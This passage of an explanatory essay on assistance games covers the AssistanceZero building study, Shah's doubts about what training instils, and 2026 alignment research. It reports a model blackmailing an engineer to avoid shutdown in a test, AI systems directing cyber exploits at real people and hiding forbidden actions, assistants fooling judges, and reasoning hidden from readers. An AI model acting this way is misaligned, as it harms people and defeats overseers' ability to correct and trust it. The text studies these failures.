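| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

To model real players, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of them alone and half with an expert helper. Models designed only to maximise reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people well, but their small mistakes accumulated. The best imitation model finished 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people finished 95%. A model that combined imitation with looking ahead finished 91% and predicted people almost as well, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

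They compared this assistant with two others that learned by imitation. One learned to continue what a builder was doing, much as a code-completion tool does. The other was trained further to copy the expert helper, which resembles the first stage of training a chatbot. The simulated player needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the two imitators, and 179 with the assistant from the assistance game. The experiment didn't include full RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left was more helpful than a step up. It therefore doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF.

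In the user study, each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the rest were in random order: alone, with the imitator of the expert, with AssistanceZero and with the human expert. Participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections, removing the other wrong blocks after a player broke one or two.

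All of this depended on the experimenters knowing which house each player wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to do something similar with language models. A written description of a task would serve as θ, one model would play the user, and another would judge the result against the description. The assistant would gain less by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would still give the work a low score. But the assistant could also fool the judge. Designers would also still need a prior and a human model, which here means choosing realistic tasks and a realistic simulated user.

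### The program that training finds

Shah's main reason for not working on assistance games is that he expects powerful AI to come from training large neural networks, where nobody writes the program that does the thinking. To be safe in the way assistance games are meant to ensure, that program would have to keep track of what people might want and learn from what they do. But training only constrains its behaviour on the training inputs, and only some of the many programs that behave the same way on those inputs reason about the user as an optimal player would. He would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if powerful AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, because designers could then write the game into it.

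Suppose training covers only the three choices a user can make in the paperclip game. One program works out what the user wants, while another makes more of whatever she made, and both get a perfect score. If a user then makes two staples and throws them in the bin, the first program might infer that she doesn't want staples, but the second makes 90 more. If there are ten such untested situations with three possible responses to each, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies fit the training equally well.

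AssistanceZero illustrates the objection, even though its designers built in planning. When they switched off the search after training and used only the network's suggested actions, the assistant did just as well as with the search, with 80.2% of the house completed and 158 actions by the player. The network had learned to act like the planner without running the search. We can't tell from its scores how it does this, or what it would do for someone who wanted a bridge instead of a house.

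How far good behaviour carries over to new situations is partly an empirical question. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calls this generalisation the "fundamental challenge" of alignment (quoted in Reece 2026, *Alignment and distrust*). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied it in Anthropic's language model, Claude (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. When researchers gave the model tools and a fictional ethical dilemma, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the training, so the model relied on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, including from science fiction.

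They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to 3%, and about three times as much of this data reduced it to 1%. A dataset in which the AI advises a *person* facing a dilemma worked equally well with a twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved behaviour in a broader audit, where training on near-copies of the test had not helped much.

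This supports Shah's worry, since a model can learn to pass a test without behaving much better elsewhere. But it also shows that some kinds of training carry over surprisingly well. It doesn't show whether the model reasons like an optimal assistant, because the reasons in the training data were explanations written for users, and a model could learn to give such explanations without acting on them.

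*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more grounds for optimism. AI agents looked for ways to train away ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only a proxy for real misbehaviour, and that the study didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, improvements did survive further reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at making the model harmless.

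Lindsey (2026), who studies the internals of Anthropic's models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents are compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because that study covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

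It takes a great many tests to rule out rare failures in a finished assistant. If the assistant passes *n* independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so ruling out a one-in-a-million disaster would take about three million tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble the situations in which people will use the assistant, which is hard to ensure when they use it for almost everything.

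Looking inside the assistant might require fewer tests. AssistanceZero's network outputs an explicit prediction of the house, which an inspector can compare with the real plan. A language model has no such output for its estimate of what its user wants, so people often read its written reasoning instead. Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so Lindsey's team is working on ways to read a model's internal activity directly. To recognise an optimal assistant by looking inside it, an inspector would have to find the model's estimate of what its user wants and check that this estimate drives the model's actions.
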